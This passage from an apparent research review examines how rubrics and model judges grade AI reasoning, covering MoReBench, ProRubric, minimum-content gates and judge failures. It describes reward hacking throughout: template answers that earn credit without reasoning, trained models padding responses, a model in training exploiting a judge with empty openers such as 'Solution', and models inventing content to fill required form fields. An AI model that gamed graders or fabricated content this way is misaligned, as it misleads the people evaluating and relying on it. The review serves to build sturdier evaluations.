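Gemini 3 Flash stayed near 57% however many model-written rubrics it sampled, but reached 75% with two human-written criteria per question and 85% with eight. Across five automatic methods, the generated rubrics included only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the generated criteria matched no human one.

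One user asked for Java code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB in "all the cases". The human-written rubric required the response to acknowledge that this was unrealistic. The model-written rubric instead required specific programming tools that the user had not mentioned, and it led the judge to prefer a response that falsely claimed to cover everything.

Zhang and colleagues tested choices between whole responses, not grading of reasoning traces. They also used human preferences to define the right choice, which may have given human rubrics some advantage. Even so, the gap is large enough that grading with an unreviewed model-written rubric is risky.

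### Dividing, weighting and penalizing

When a criterion bundles several requirements, the judge has to give an answer that meets only some of them either too much credit or none. Chiu and colleagues told reviewers to split "identifies the problem and suggests a solution" into two criteria, and to merge any criteria that tested the same thing. But if a writer splits the easy parts of an answer into more criteria than the hard parts, the easy parts count for more of the total score unless the weights compensate.

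Weights in MoReBench run from +3, for something without which a response is fundamentally flawed, down to +1 for a useful extra. Negative weights run from −1 for a minor fault to −3 for an error that makes the response harmful or invalidates its reasoning. A response earns credit for meeting positive criteria and for avoiding negative ones:

score = (weight of positive criteria met + weight of negative criteria avoided) / total weight

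The formula ignores the minus signs when it adds up the weights. The rubric for the climbing case has 18 positive criteria worth 45 points and two penalties worth 3 points each. One penalty is for claiming that either option is universally correct, and the other is for recommending that the team leave Alex behind with Maya. A blank response avoids both penalties, so it scores 6 out of 51, or 12%.

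A template response could score much higher without making any inference of its own. Suppose it restates the dilemma, notes that each option has implications, lists several moral issues and names the conflict between safety and research. It repeats what the scenario says about Alex's ability, Maya's wishes, the grant and the team's reputation, then states a choice and adds that the choice fits its values. A lenient judge could award it 24 of the 45 positive points, which comes to 59% once the avoided penalties are counted.

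Other criteria in the same rubric are harder to satisfy this way. One, worth 3 points, requires the response to consider that sickness in the strongest climber could signal danger for everyone else, which the scenario does not mention. Giving such criteria more weight would lower the share of points a template can earn, but a response could still make up for missing inferences with easy points. The next section covers thresholds and gates, which address this problem.

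Penalties are useful against harmful advice and false claims, but they do little against empty responses, because a response that commits to nothing rarely triggers them. The medical benchmark HealthBench divides a response's total points by the positive points available and raises any negative total to zero, so a blank response scores zero. Chiu and colleagues rejected that formula because it gives zero both to a response that meets no criteria and to one that is also harmful.

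### One judgement or many

The judge in MoReBench grades one criterion at a time, yes or no. This shows where a response fell short, but it may not give the most accurate total score. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND, compared five ways of having language models score open-ended answers, using five models and four benchmarks that experts had already graded.

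Giving the model a single rubric worked best, cutting the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points. Breaking the task into separate criteria consistently did worse than the simpler methods. A list of items sometimes helped small models or tasks with many criteria, but had no consistent advantage.

This is good evidence against assuming that more structure makes a grader more accurate. However, Dev and colleagues measured closeness to expert scores, not the ability to detect empty steps. A judge that gives one overall judgement can also excuse a failure because the response is strong elsewhere. In one case from RubricBench, the human rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one response did not provide it, then chose that response for its better explanation. A team that wants only a total should start with a single judgement, but one that wants to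 refuse credit for particular empty parts needs a verdict on each part and should check those verdicts against human ones.

### MoReBench: rubrics for moral dilemmas

Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 specialists in moral philosophy, nearly two-thirds of them with doctorates, to write rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas. In most dilemmas a person wants advice, and in the rest an AI system must decide for itself what to do. Each rubric has 20 to 49 criteria, for a total of 23,018, and a second expert reviewed every rubric. The writers sorted the criteria into five dimensions. The last column shows the average share of criteria that the reasoning traces of 14 models from 2025 satisfied on half of the dilemmas.

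| Dimension | What it covers | Share of criteria | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Relevant considerations and assumptions | 38.6% | 52.7% |
| Clear process | Systematic, well-supported reasoning | 13.1% | 53.6% |
| Logical process | How the considerations interact and lead to a conclusion | 24.2% | 47.9% |
| Helpful outcome | The available actions and their implications | 16.1% | 50.1% |
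| Harmless outcome | Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 7.9% | 81.1% |

The models did best at avoiding harm and worst at connecting considerations to each other. Their high scores for avoiding harm may partly reflect the scoring method, since both "harmless" criteria in the climbing rubric are penalties, and an empty response would incur neither. MoReBench scores were almost uncorrelated with scores on mathematics, programming or general reasoning tests.

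Longer traces had an advantage because they had more chances to meet a criterion. The largest model did not score highest in any of the five model families, and the researchers suggest that smaller models spelled out more of their reasoning. When they multiplied each model's score by 1,000 and divided it by the model's average trace length in characters, the largest model came first in four of the five families. This correction penalizes length whether or not the added text is useful.

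Most of these failures are omissions, but at least one printed example comes close to empty reasoning. In it, an AI system at a chess academy must decide whether to reduce the help it gives students. One criterion requires the reasoning to consider that weaker independent thinking would hurt the students' tournament results. Gemini 2.5 Pro's trace included statements that understanding every perspective was crucial and that it would evaluate conflicts, but it didn't include that connection, so it earned no credit. Companies such as Google usually release only a summary of a model's trace, so the step may have been in the full trace but left out of the summary.

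The researchers tested the rubrics by having experts write arguments of low, medium and high quality for 30 dilemmas, and the scores separated the three levels. A second group wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite conclusions. The two high-quality sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, so the rubrics did not noticeably favour either side. These scores also show that a good argument of about 500 words can miss many criteria, so a model's failure to meet them all is weak evidence of poor reasoning. The experts imitated a typical middle-school student when writing the low-quality arguments, and the test did not include fluent but empty text.

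### Were the criteria too narrow?

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that MoReBench underrates models. They asked models to write a rubric for each dilemma, as the experts had done. Rubrics from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the human criteria, counted by weight, while the same models' ordinary responses scored 68% to 72%. The models could evidently identify considerations that they left out of their answers.

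Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that knowing the considerations is only part of reasoning. The coverage test also barely distinguishes strong models from weak ones, since rubrics from a model with only 3 billion parameters covered 81%. The much lower coverage in RubricBench is compatible with these figures because that study used different tasks, shorter rubrics and a stricter rule for matching criteria.

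In 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that the rubrics written by 11 models also contained but the human ones lacked, and 2,542 that appeared only in the human rubrics. But 45% of the model-only points concerned practical wisdom or the framing of the problem, compared with 21% of the human-only points. For example, 816 of the model-only points were about connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, which is good advice for any dilemma and easy to satisfy with a stock sentence.

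Their main objection is that many criteria are worded too narrowly. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 human-written criteria and judged 44% of them too closely tied to one line of argument, contrary to the benchmark's instructions. It proposed broader versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. With the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

One original criterion required the response to explain that refusing medication "leaves your therapist with an unclear path forward". This was too narrow, because a good response could easily omit it. The new version requires a response that "addresses the practical implications of declining medication", including the effect on treatment options and future care. The change removed an unfair requirement, but it also made the criterion depend more on whether the response mentions the implications and less on what it says about them.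 A lenient judge might accept "declining medication has implications for your treatment and future care", which only restates the criterion.

The scores are consistent with that reading. Three strong models scored about 96% on the rewritten criteria, up from 59%, and two small ones scored 94%, up from 54%. Criteria that nearly every model meets do little to separate good reasoning from bad. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the original wording had hidden the models' ability, which is probably true of some criteria. Scoring deliberately empty responses under both versions would show how much of the gain came from easier criteria, but they did not run that test.

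### ReasoningMath-Plus: the steps a solution needs

A mathematics problem usually allows fewer good arguments than a moral dilemma, so a rubric can list the steps a solution needs. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues did this in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) for ReasoningMath-Plus, a benchmark of 150 problems. Each problem has a skeleton of 2 to 10 assertions that together are enough to derive the answer. A skeleton for the coat problem might contain three assertions: the discount leaves €80, the tax is €16, and the total of €96 is less than €100.

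Gemini 3 Pro compares each step of a model's solution with the skeleton and marks it valid or invalid. It accepts paraphrases, but the step has to commit to the assertion. A formula then turns the marks into a process score, with a minimum of zero:

process score = 10 × (valid steps / all steps) − length penalty − early-error penalty

The length penalty depends on r, the difference between the number of steps and the length of the skeleton, divided by the length of the skeleton. It equals 4 × r × eʳ, or 1.5 times that if the solution is shorter than the skeleton, up to a maximum of 3 points. The early-error penalty depends on t, the position of the first invalid step:

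early-error penalty = 5 × (1 − H(t − 1) / H_max)

H(t) is the cumulative hazard. It is the sum, for each step up to t, of the chance that a solution with no earlier errors goes wrong at that step. The researchers estimated it from the models' own solutions. A solution loses the full 5 points for an error in the first step, fewer for later errors, and nothing extra for errors after step 25. The idea is that an early mistake usually spoils the steps that follow.

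Under this rule, the template response to the coat problem scores zero even if the judge accepts its conclusion. Its first two steps make none of the assertions, so its base score is at most 3.3, and the early-error penalty reduces that to zero. But the rule can also penalize sound solutions. A student could solve the problem in one step by noting that 0.8 × 1.2 is less than 1, and a careful student might take six steps. Both solutions differ enough from the three-step skeleton to lose 3 points, even if the judge accepts every step.

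How well a skeleton protects against empty steps also depends on whether it includes intermediate results. In one published example, the solver must combine six numbers to reach a target, using the highest-scoring operations. The skeleton tells the solver to list or derive combinations, select the best and verify it, but gives no intermediate result. A model could satisfy much of this skeleton just by saying it had done these things.

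Zheng and colleagues tested 14 models and compared the best answer score, 5.8 out of 10, with an average of 4.36. That average covers all the models and uses a blended score, weighted 70% on process and 30% on the answer. The best blended score was 5.14, roughly 0.7 points below the best answer score. The models answered 996 of 2,100 attempts correctly, which gives an average answer score of about 4.7, roughly 0.4 points above the blended average. Even these smaller gaps do not measure faulty reasoning alone, because the two penalties typically removed about 3 points, partly for length.

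Of the 996 correct answers, 66 (6.6%) had process scores of 3 or below. The researchers call these lucky guesses, but they did not separate wrong steps from empty ones.

Three annotators also scored the solutions, giving up to 7 of 10 points for covering the skeleton of reference steps. Even so, a judge given only the correct answer agreed with them more closely than a judge given the skeleton (a weighted kappa of 0.61 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement). Zheng and colleagues suspect that the judge with the skeleton was too strict with valid solutions that took a different approach.

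### How rubrics fail

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) catalogues faults in rubrics. Experts annotated 85 rubrics from five collections and revised their categories until they found no new kinds of fault. The table lists the eight final categories and how often each appeared in human-written and model-written rubrics.

| Failure | What is wrong | Human | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Terms such as "clear" have no stated standard | 52.6% | 86.7% |
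| Non-atomic | One criterion bundles several requirements | 26.3% | 60.0% |
| Ungrounded | The judge lacks the facts or limits needed to check a criterion | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| Misaligned or rigid | It tests the wrong thing or excludes good answers | 63.2% | 20.0% |
| Missing criteria | No criterion covers a requirement of the task | 47.4% | 36.7% |
| Hackable | Padding can earn a top score | 0.0% | 13.3% |
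| Low signal | Good and bad responses score about the same | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Redundant | Several criteria reward the same thing | 26.3% | 23.3% |

Presence criteria can make a rubric hackable or low in signal, while badly written substance criteria can make it rigid. The human rubrics were more often rigid, which fits Zhu and Lazar's complaint, and the model-written ones were more often vague. The percentages are consistent with samples as small as 19 human and 30 model-written rubrics, so the 13.3% for hackable rubrics may represent only four rubrics. Qi and colleagues recommend having models draft the criteria for broad coverage and experts correct them.

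A model may not reliably find these faults. When GPT-5.2 looked for them in 50 rubrics, it detected subjective wording well, with an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1. But its F1 score for hackable rubrics was 0, which means it correctly identified none. To find hackable rubrics, Qi and colleagues have human annotators ask whether a poor response could easily earn full marks. A rubric writer can test this by writing a template response and scoring it before using the rubric on a model.

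## How does a minimum-content threshold work, and where should it be set?

A minimum-content threshold is a rule that part of a response earns no credit unless it contains a stated minimum of problem-specific content. The term has no standard definition. The closest published mechanisms are gates, vetoes, failure clauses and penalty criteria.

A gate is a condition that a response must meet before other criteria count. One task in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, requires instructions for a cutting machine. The response scores zero if the tool would collide with the workpiece or gouge it, however closely the finished shape matches the reference. A veto cancels the score when the response breaks a rule. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the whole score by zero if the response violates any of its criteria against reward hacking. A failure clause is a sentence in a criterion that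 names a condition under which the criterion fails, whatever else the response contains. A penalty criterion subtracts points. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) subtracts points for a violation but gives none for avoiding one, so a blank response can't earn points that way, as it can in MoReBench.

Researchers mostly built these methods to stop unsafe or wrong answers, and tested them on final responses instead of reasoning traces. The arithmetic is the same for empty steps, but the measured gains may not carry over.

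### Kinds of floor

The minimum can be an amount of text, a particular kind of content, or a connection to the rest of the argument. The table applies five possible minimums to the coat problem.

| Floor | Example rule | A bad step that passes | A sound step that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | At least 30 words about the tax | 30 words on why taxes matter | "Tax on €80 is €16" |
| Item count | At least three assumptions | Three invented assumptions | The one assumption that matters |
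| Specific content | States the amount of tax | "The tax is €18" | "0.8 × 1.2 is less than 1" |
| Link to a later step | A later step uses the tax figure | A wrong figure that the total uses | A second calculation that confirms the total |
| Cap on the total | At most half marks without a comparison to €100 | An empty step in any other part | A valid comparison that the judge overlooks |

A minimum length is easy to check, but also easy to meet with padding. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, uses the crudest published version, subtracting 0.6 from the reward if the reasoning trace is empty. This stops the model from skipping its reasoning, but the model can avoid the penalty by writing any single sentence. With a higher minimum word count, it could still pass by adding more padding.

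A content floor is harder to satisfy with stock phrases. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, have the judge give each criterion three scores from 0 to 1. Satisfaction measures whether the response fulfils the requirement, coverage whether the required information or action is there at all, and support whether the evidence backs it up. The credit is the lowest of the three:

credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

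If a judge gives a vague answer 0.9 for satisfaction but 0.1 for coverage, the answer earns at most 0.1. Fan and Yoon also pair each training question with a copy in which one relevant fact differs, such as a patient's age, and give each copy its own rubric. This resembles the transfer test for emptiness, because a sentence that would suit both patients should not satisfy a criterion that depends on age. They also have a small model answer multiple-choice questions about the case from the response alone, keeping only questions it cannot answer without the response. Removing the coverage and support checks lowered scores by 1.22 points on one medical benchmark and 2.59 on another, with one training run per setting.

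The closest published method to checking whether a later step uses an earlier one links grading criteria instead of steps. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, reduce the credit for using evidence when the evidence itself is not factual. A rubric writer could apply the same idea to the use test by crediting a definition only if a later step relies on it. This would deny credit to unneeded definitions, but also to abandoned attempts that rule something out.

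A grader can make one part of a response essential by capping the total score when that part is missing. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, a response that misses the core conclusion scores zero, however good its details are. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a programming benchmark, a response that fails one of the "blockers" can't earn full credit but still gets some partial credit. The partial credit is meant to keep differences between models visible. Four of the models tested earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of runs, so a pass-or-fail score would have made them look nearly identical.

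### Why a sum rewards empty parts

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes a plain or weighted sum of the criterion scores as the default way to combine them. In a weighted sum, the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Suppose a medical rubric has one hard criterion worth 5 points, sending the patient to hospital, and ten easy ones worth 1 point each, such as advice to rest and drink water. A response that doesn't send the patient to hospital but includes all the easy advice scores 10/15, or 0.67. A response that does, and includes three pieces of easy advice, scores 8/15, or 0.53. Doubling the weight of the hard criterion reverses the order, but the first response still scores 10/20, or 0.50.

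Labeling a criterion essential doesn't make it a minimum requirement if the score is still a weighted average. Gunjal and colleagues told their rubric-writing model that omitting an essential item "invalidates the response", but in a weighted average, the omission lowers the score only by that item's weight.

Suppose a rubric grades a response with five parts. Each part has a presence criterion with weight 1 and a substance criterion with weight 2, so the maximum score is 15. With gates, a part earns its 3 points only if it meets both criteria.

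| Response | Presence criteria only | Weighted sum | Gated parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five empty parts | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Three real parts, two missing | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Three real parts, two empty | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Five real parts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the sum, a model that writes three real parts can raise its score from 0.60 to 0.73 by adding two empty ones. With gates, adding them doesn't change its score, so a threshold removes the reward for template-filling but doesn't penalize it.

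In this simple case, deleting the presence criteria would have the same effect as the gates, because a part can't have substance without being present. Gates are more useful when a part needs several things that can occur separately. For example, a response can name the strongest objection without answering it, or answer an objection that nobody would raise.

### ProRubric

The most direct test of this idea is in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which introduces a method called ProRubric. A language model sorts a checklist of criteria into two to five groups, called dimensions, that follow the stages of the task. In medical triage, the stages are ruling out emergencies, investigating, and deciding where the patient should go. The model rewrites each group as a short description ending in a failure clause. A dimension counts only if all its criteria hold:

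D = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

reward = (W₁D₁ + W₂D₂ + … + W_K D_K) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_K)

q is 1 if the response meets a positive criterion or avoids a penalized behaviour, and 0 otherwise. D is therefore 1 or 0 for each dimension, and W is the total weight of the dimension's criteria, ignoring minus signs.

The grouping changes what a model in training gains by improving on one criterion. Under a sum, making a criterion more likely to hold always pays at the same rate, its share of the total weight. With gates, the rate depends on the rest of the dimension:

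rate = (W / total weight) × (probability that all the other criteria in the dimension hold)

Suppose a dimension has three criteria of weight 1 in a rubric with a total weight of 12. The model meets two easy criteria 90% of the time each and a hard one 10% of the time. Under a sum, meeting any one of them adds 0.083 to the reward. With gates, the model earns the dimension's 0.25 only if it meets all three. If the criteria are independent, meeting an easy one then adds 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.02, to the expected reward, while meeting the hard one adds nine times as much, 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.20. But if the model met each of the three only 10% of the time, meeting any one would add just 0.0025, and the model would have little to learn from.

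One training question comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its original rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points in total. ProRubric turns them into four dimensions: recognising the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). The total score is still the sum of the dimensions, so a response that never tells the patient to seek urgent care can earn 174 of the 233 points, or 75%.

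**Testing the reward before training.** The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale. They compared the weighted sum, ProRubric, and plain grouping, which uses ProRubric's groups but keeps the criteria's original wording.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Plain grouping | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
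| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The first edit is the closest example here to an empty step. The sum rewards it, but plain grouping does not. ProRubric's 2.2 points may be noise, since the interval runs from −0.1 to 4.5. Its failure clauses are more effective against the needless test, which none of the original criteria prohibited.

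Deleting the key recommendation lowers the score surprisingly little under all three rewards. One likely reason is that many of the untrained answers had already failed the relevant dimension, so the deletion couldn't lower their score on it any further.

The team then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with each reward, and a language model scored its answers in two ways. Coverage is the score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, using criteria written for each question. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and the training did not use, such as whether a response recommends emergency care clearly or buries it in text.

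| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Plain grouping | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 |
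| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the sum raised coverage, but appropriateness fell by more than half. The resulting model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that prompt, while the ProRubric model wrote 5,277 characters and met both. Halving the limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness, so length alone does not explain the difference.

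The results do not show that hard gates are necessary. Partial credit within each dimension did about as well, and so did asking the judge for one overall score. In both alternatives, no criterion earns points by itself. In the single-dimension version, however, about two-thirds of the groups of sampled responses received identical rewards, so a training method that compares responses within a group has no differences to learn from in those groups.

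ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 appropriateness points lost under the sum, but its model still scored much lower than the untrained one. Because ProRubric adds the dimension scores together, extra material can still raise the total, and answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 9,800. The team also tried a simpler change, adding one criterion for whether the response answers the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking. This raised appropriateness to 34.2 under the sum and 43.1 with ProRubric. However, the added criterion is nearly the same as the physicians' criteria, so some of the gain comes from training on the test's own standard.

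The wording of the criteria also matters. In science, where the criteria required specific derivations, naming an item left the weighted sum unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. Appropriateness, measured with a different set of general criteria, still fell by 11.2 points because the sum also gave credit for correct but unrequested material. In creative and practical writing, appropriateness rose by 16.0 points under the sum. Grouping can be a disadvantage when a question calls for breadth. On ResearchQA, whose questions call for broad surveys of research, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the sum 62.9.

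### Judge errors and short answers

A gate that gives credit only when a response meets every criterion compounds the judge's errors. If a judge is right on 92% of criteria and its errors are independent, it judges all five criteria in a gate correctly 66% of the time (0.92⁵), so a response that meets all five would lose its credit in about a third of cases. In practice, errors cluster somewhat, so somewhat fewer responses are misjudged. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that was right on 95.0% of criteria and got every criterion right for 87.3% of responses. With an average of 3.15 criteria per response, independent errors would have given about 85%.

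Most of the harm is to good responses. A part that fails one of the five criteria passes the gate only if the judge wrongly credits that criterion and judges the other four correctly, which happens about 6% of the time.

Small gates can be worth using despite this drawback. With the same 92%-accurate judge, the response with five real parts in the earlier example would average 0.92 under the sum and 0.85 with gates. The template would average 0.36 under the sum and 0.07 with gates, so gates would widen the gap between the two responses from 0.56 to 0.77. Putting all ten criteria in one gate would be much worse, because a perfect response would pass only 43% of the time. These figures assume that the judge is equally accurate on met and unmet criteria. A judge that often marks empty text as meeting the criteria would weaken any gate.

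Softer gates reduce the loss. Lv and colleagues discount a criterion's credit when a prerequisite is doubtful, instead of cancelling it:

adjusted credit = p × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

Here p is the judge's score for the criterion and q is the score for its prerequisite. λ is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails, set at 0.2 for strong prerequisites and 0.6 for weak ones. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, a strong prerequisite reduces the credit to 0.25, while a hard gate would reduce it to zero. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this rule averaged 72.6 on three benchmarks, compared with 66.4 with a plain sum and 64.0 with hard gates. In cases that people labelled, hard gates kept 23% of the credit for criteria whose prerequisites held, while the softer rule kept 65%.

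In contrast, *AdvancedIF* (2025), a study of how well models follow instructions, found that rewarding a response only if it met every criterion led to a score of 58.1, compared with 53.6 for rewarding the fraction of criteria met. However, the benchmark also counted only responses that met every criterion, so the stricter reward matched the test. The fractional reward still did better on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, scoring 64.4 compared with 56.4. Many of the criteria concerned things like list order or heading format, which are easier to judge than whether an argument has substance.

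ProRubric's judge gives a single verdict on each dimension, bundling several requirements together. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) also counts this kind of bundling as a fault. A single verdict avoids multiplying separate verdicts, but it doesn't record which requirement failed. If the judge instead marks each criterion separately and a formula then applies the gate, a reviewer can see why a part scored zero.

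If the threshold is too high, even a perfect judge will penalize good answers. In the car-accident rubric, a response fails the emergency dimension if it omits advice not to eat or drink. "Go to the emergency department now" would therefore lose all 59 points, as would a response that treated the accident as trivial. Extra requirements can also accumulate as people or models revise a rubric. In one test in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), the share of correct reports that passed a checklist fell from 95.8% to 70.8% after the checklist was automatically revised.

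### Mandatory parts can produce invention

Requiring content is risky when the model may have none to give. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested this with questions that could not be answered from the input. In one set, the model was given a social-media post with the number of likes and replies but none of the replies' text. It had to describe how people had reacted, so any specific description was invented.

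Each of 13 models answered in three formats that gave it different levels of freedom to abstain: ordinary prose, a form that allowed "insufficient evidence" or a blank value in every field, and a form whose required fields had no such option. The table shows how often each model invented a reaction, usually over 40 trials.

| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
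| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

The clearest evidence that the form itself can cause invention comes from GPT-5.5, which almost never invented a reaction in the other formats. Most of the open models invented one even in prose, so the form could add little. Haiku's rate was 0% and Opus's was 13% largely because they refused to fill in the form, Haiku in all 40 trials and Opus in 39 of 53.

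Letting models decline to answer often failed too. Usman tested five open models with software that forced their output to fit the form but allowed "insufficient evidence" or a blank. In about 200 trials, the models never used this option for the overall sentiment, the main themes or the sample quotation. They used it 12 times for the level of controversy, after inventing everything else.

The type of field also mattered. In a second test, a customer had phoned a support line but nobody had transcribed the call. When GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from a list, it invented one in all 20 trials. When the form required a list of complaints, it invented some in 3 of 20 trials. It never invented a quotation, because that field accepted free text and the model could write that none was available.

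A reasoning rubric usually asks for free text, so a model can honestly answer "I found no serious objection". Under a minimum-content threshold, a strict judge may give that answer no credit. A model could then learn in training to invent an objection, because that would score higher than honestly reporting none. A threshold meant to prevent empty content can therefore make wrong content more likely. Usman did not test trained rubrics or reasoning traces, so this risk is plausible but unmeasured.

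### Accepting "not applicable"

A response should be allowed to say that a part does not apply, provided it gives a reason specific to the problem. If a rubric for the coat problem required a currency conversion, "Not applicable, because the price and the tax are both in euros" should pass, because it refers to the problem and could be false. "Not applicable in this case" should get no credit, since it could appear in any response. Opus did something similar in the customer-support test when it replaced the required form with its own, which included a status of "insufficient data" and a reason.

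A part that doesn't apply shouldn't lower the score. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, removes a requirement from both the points earned and the points available if the event that triggers it never occurs. In the five-part example, a response with three real parts and two that truly don't apply would score 9/9 instead of 9/15.

This rule is safe in *Bank-World* because the test's own record shows whether the event occurred. If the model could decide which parts apply, it could answer one easy part, declare the other four inapplicable and score 3/3. The rubric writer should therefore mark in advance which parts might not apply, or the judge should check the model's reason for skipping a part against the problem. If a part applies but the evidence is missing, the model can earn credit for saying so, but the part should stay in the total.

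### Where to set the floor

A reasonable starting point is one claim per part that depends on the problem and matters to the argument, in any form a competent reader could follow. For example, "0.8 × 1.2 is less than 1" would be enough. It is best to cap the whole score only when the answer would be useless or dangerous without the missing part. Anything beyond the minimum, such as extra detail or a second objection, can earn ordinary points once the part has passed.

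The threshold then needs testing on responses already known to be empty or to be terse but sound. Empty ones are easy to make from real responses. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit and used a model to delete the content that a particular criterion required, leaving the generic statements around it. Their two judges still gave credit for the criterion in 82.0% and 69.8% of the cases where they had credited the original, so a threshold that relied on either judge would have let most of the emptied responses through. For the terse ones, experts can write the shortest sound version of each part. The test set should also include some valid "not applicable" answers.

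Suppose a team collects 50 empty parts and 50 that are terse but sound. A floor of one specific claim passes 4 of the empty parts and 47 of the terse ones, while a floor of two claims passes 1 empty part and 31 terse ones. The higher floor stops three more empty parts but rejects 16 more sound ones, which is rarely a good trade. If the lower floor still lets too many empty parts through, clearer wording or a better judge is worth trying before a higher floor. Even a floor that stopped all 50 empty parts might let through up to about 6% of others like them, because the sample is small.

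The judge can also be required to meet a minimum standard. *MA-Bench* (2026), which tests operational planning, accepts a judge only if it agrees with the expert majority at least as well as the experts agree with each other. The judge must also reach an F1 score of 0.80 on the items that responses fail. The second condition matters more for a threshold because it tests whether the judge catches failures. Each kind of emptiness also needs several examples. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, one procedure for revising checklists deleted a useful check because each test environment contained only one report that the check was needed to catch.

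## Can a judge tell a real step from one that is merely present?

A minimum-content threshold stops template-filling only if the judge can detect missing content. Automated graders had trouble with this long before language models, because they scored features that usually accompany good work, and a writer can supply those features without doing the work.

### Nonsense essays with top marks

Ellis Page, who developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s, distinguished the quality a grader cares about, such as apt word choice, from a measurable stand-in, such as the proportion of uncommon words. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, argues that the method has barely changed since. E-rater, the scoring engine of the American test-maker ETS, rated vocabulary partly by the rarity and length of the words. It rated organisation and development by the number of paragraphs and their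 average length.

In 2014 Perelman, a writing researcher at MIT, and three undergraduates built the BABEL generator to exploit these stand-ins. Given one to three keywords, it produces pages of gibberish full of rare words. One essay contains the sentence "Educatee on an assassination will always be a part of mankind". Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to a practice site for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and e-rater gave 16 of them the top mark of 6. Fourteen of those were between 950 and 999 words long.

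ETS responded with a detector, described in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). The detector is a classifier trained on e-rater's own features, and it separated BABEL essays from genuine ones with 100% accuracy. Among 434,656 essays from real tests, it flagged 76, and human graders had already given all of these the lowest mark or declared them unscorable.

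Perelman replied that this solved the wrong problem. Nobody can run BABEL in an exam room, but students can memorise rare words and pad their paragraphs, and a detector for BABEL's output would probably miss essays written that way. Cahill and colleagues agree that BABEL is only one gaming strategy, and they recount a 2001 experiment in which experts tried to write essays that e-rater would misjudge. The experts found it easier to get a score that was too high than one that was too low. When language models began writing essays, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *AI-generated Essays*, again found limitations in e-rater and recommended new features to capture deeper thinking.

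E-rater could not follow an argument, so its failure says little about judges that can.

### Openers credited as correct answers

Language models used as judges have a similar weakness. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered it when a training run collapsed, as they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their judge, the open model Qwen2.5-72B, received a question, a reference answer and a response, and had to determine whether the response matched the reference. The model in training began to produce responses of fewer than 30 tokens (words or word fragments), such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking them correct.

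The team then tested a range of judges on ten responses that contained no answer. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark. The other six were openers, including "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in four languages. The table shows how often some judges credited these responses, both on average over five sets of questions and in the worst combination of response and question set.

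| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
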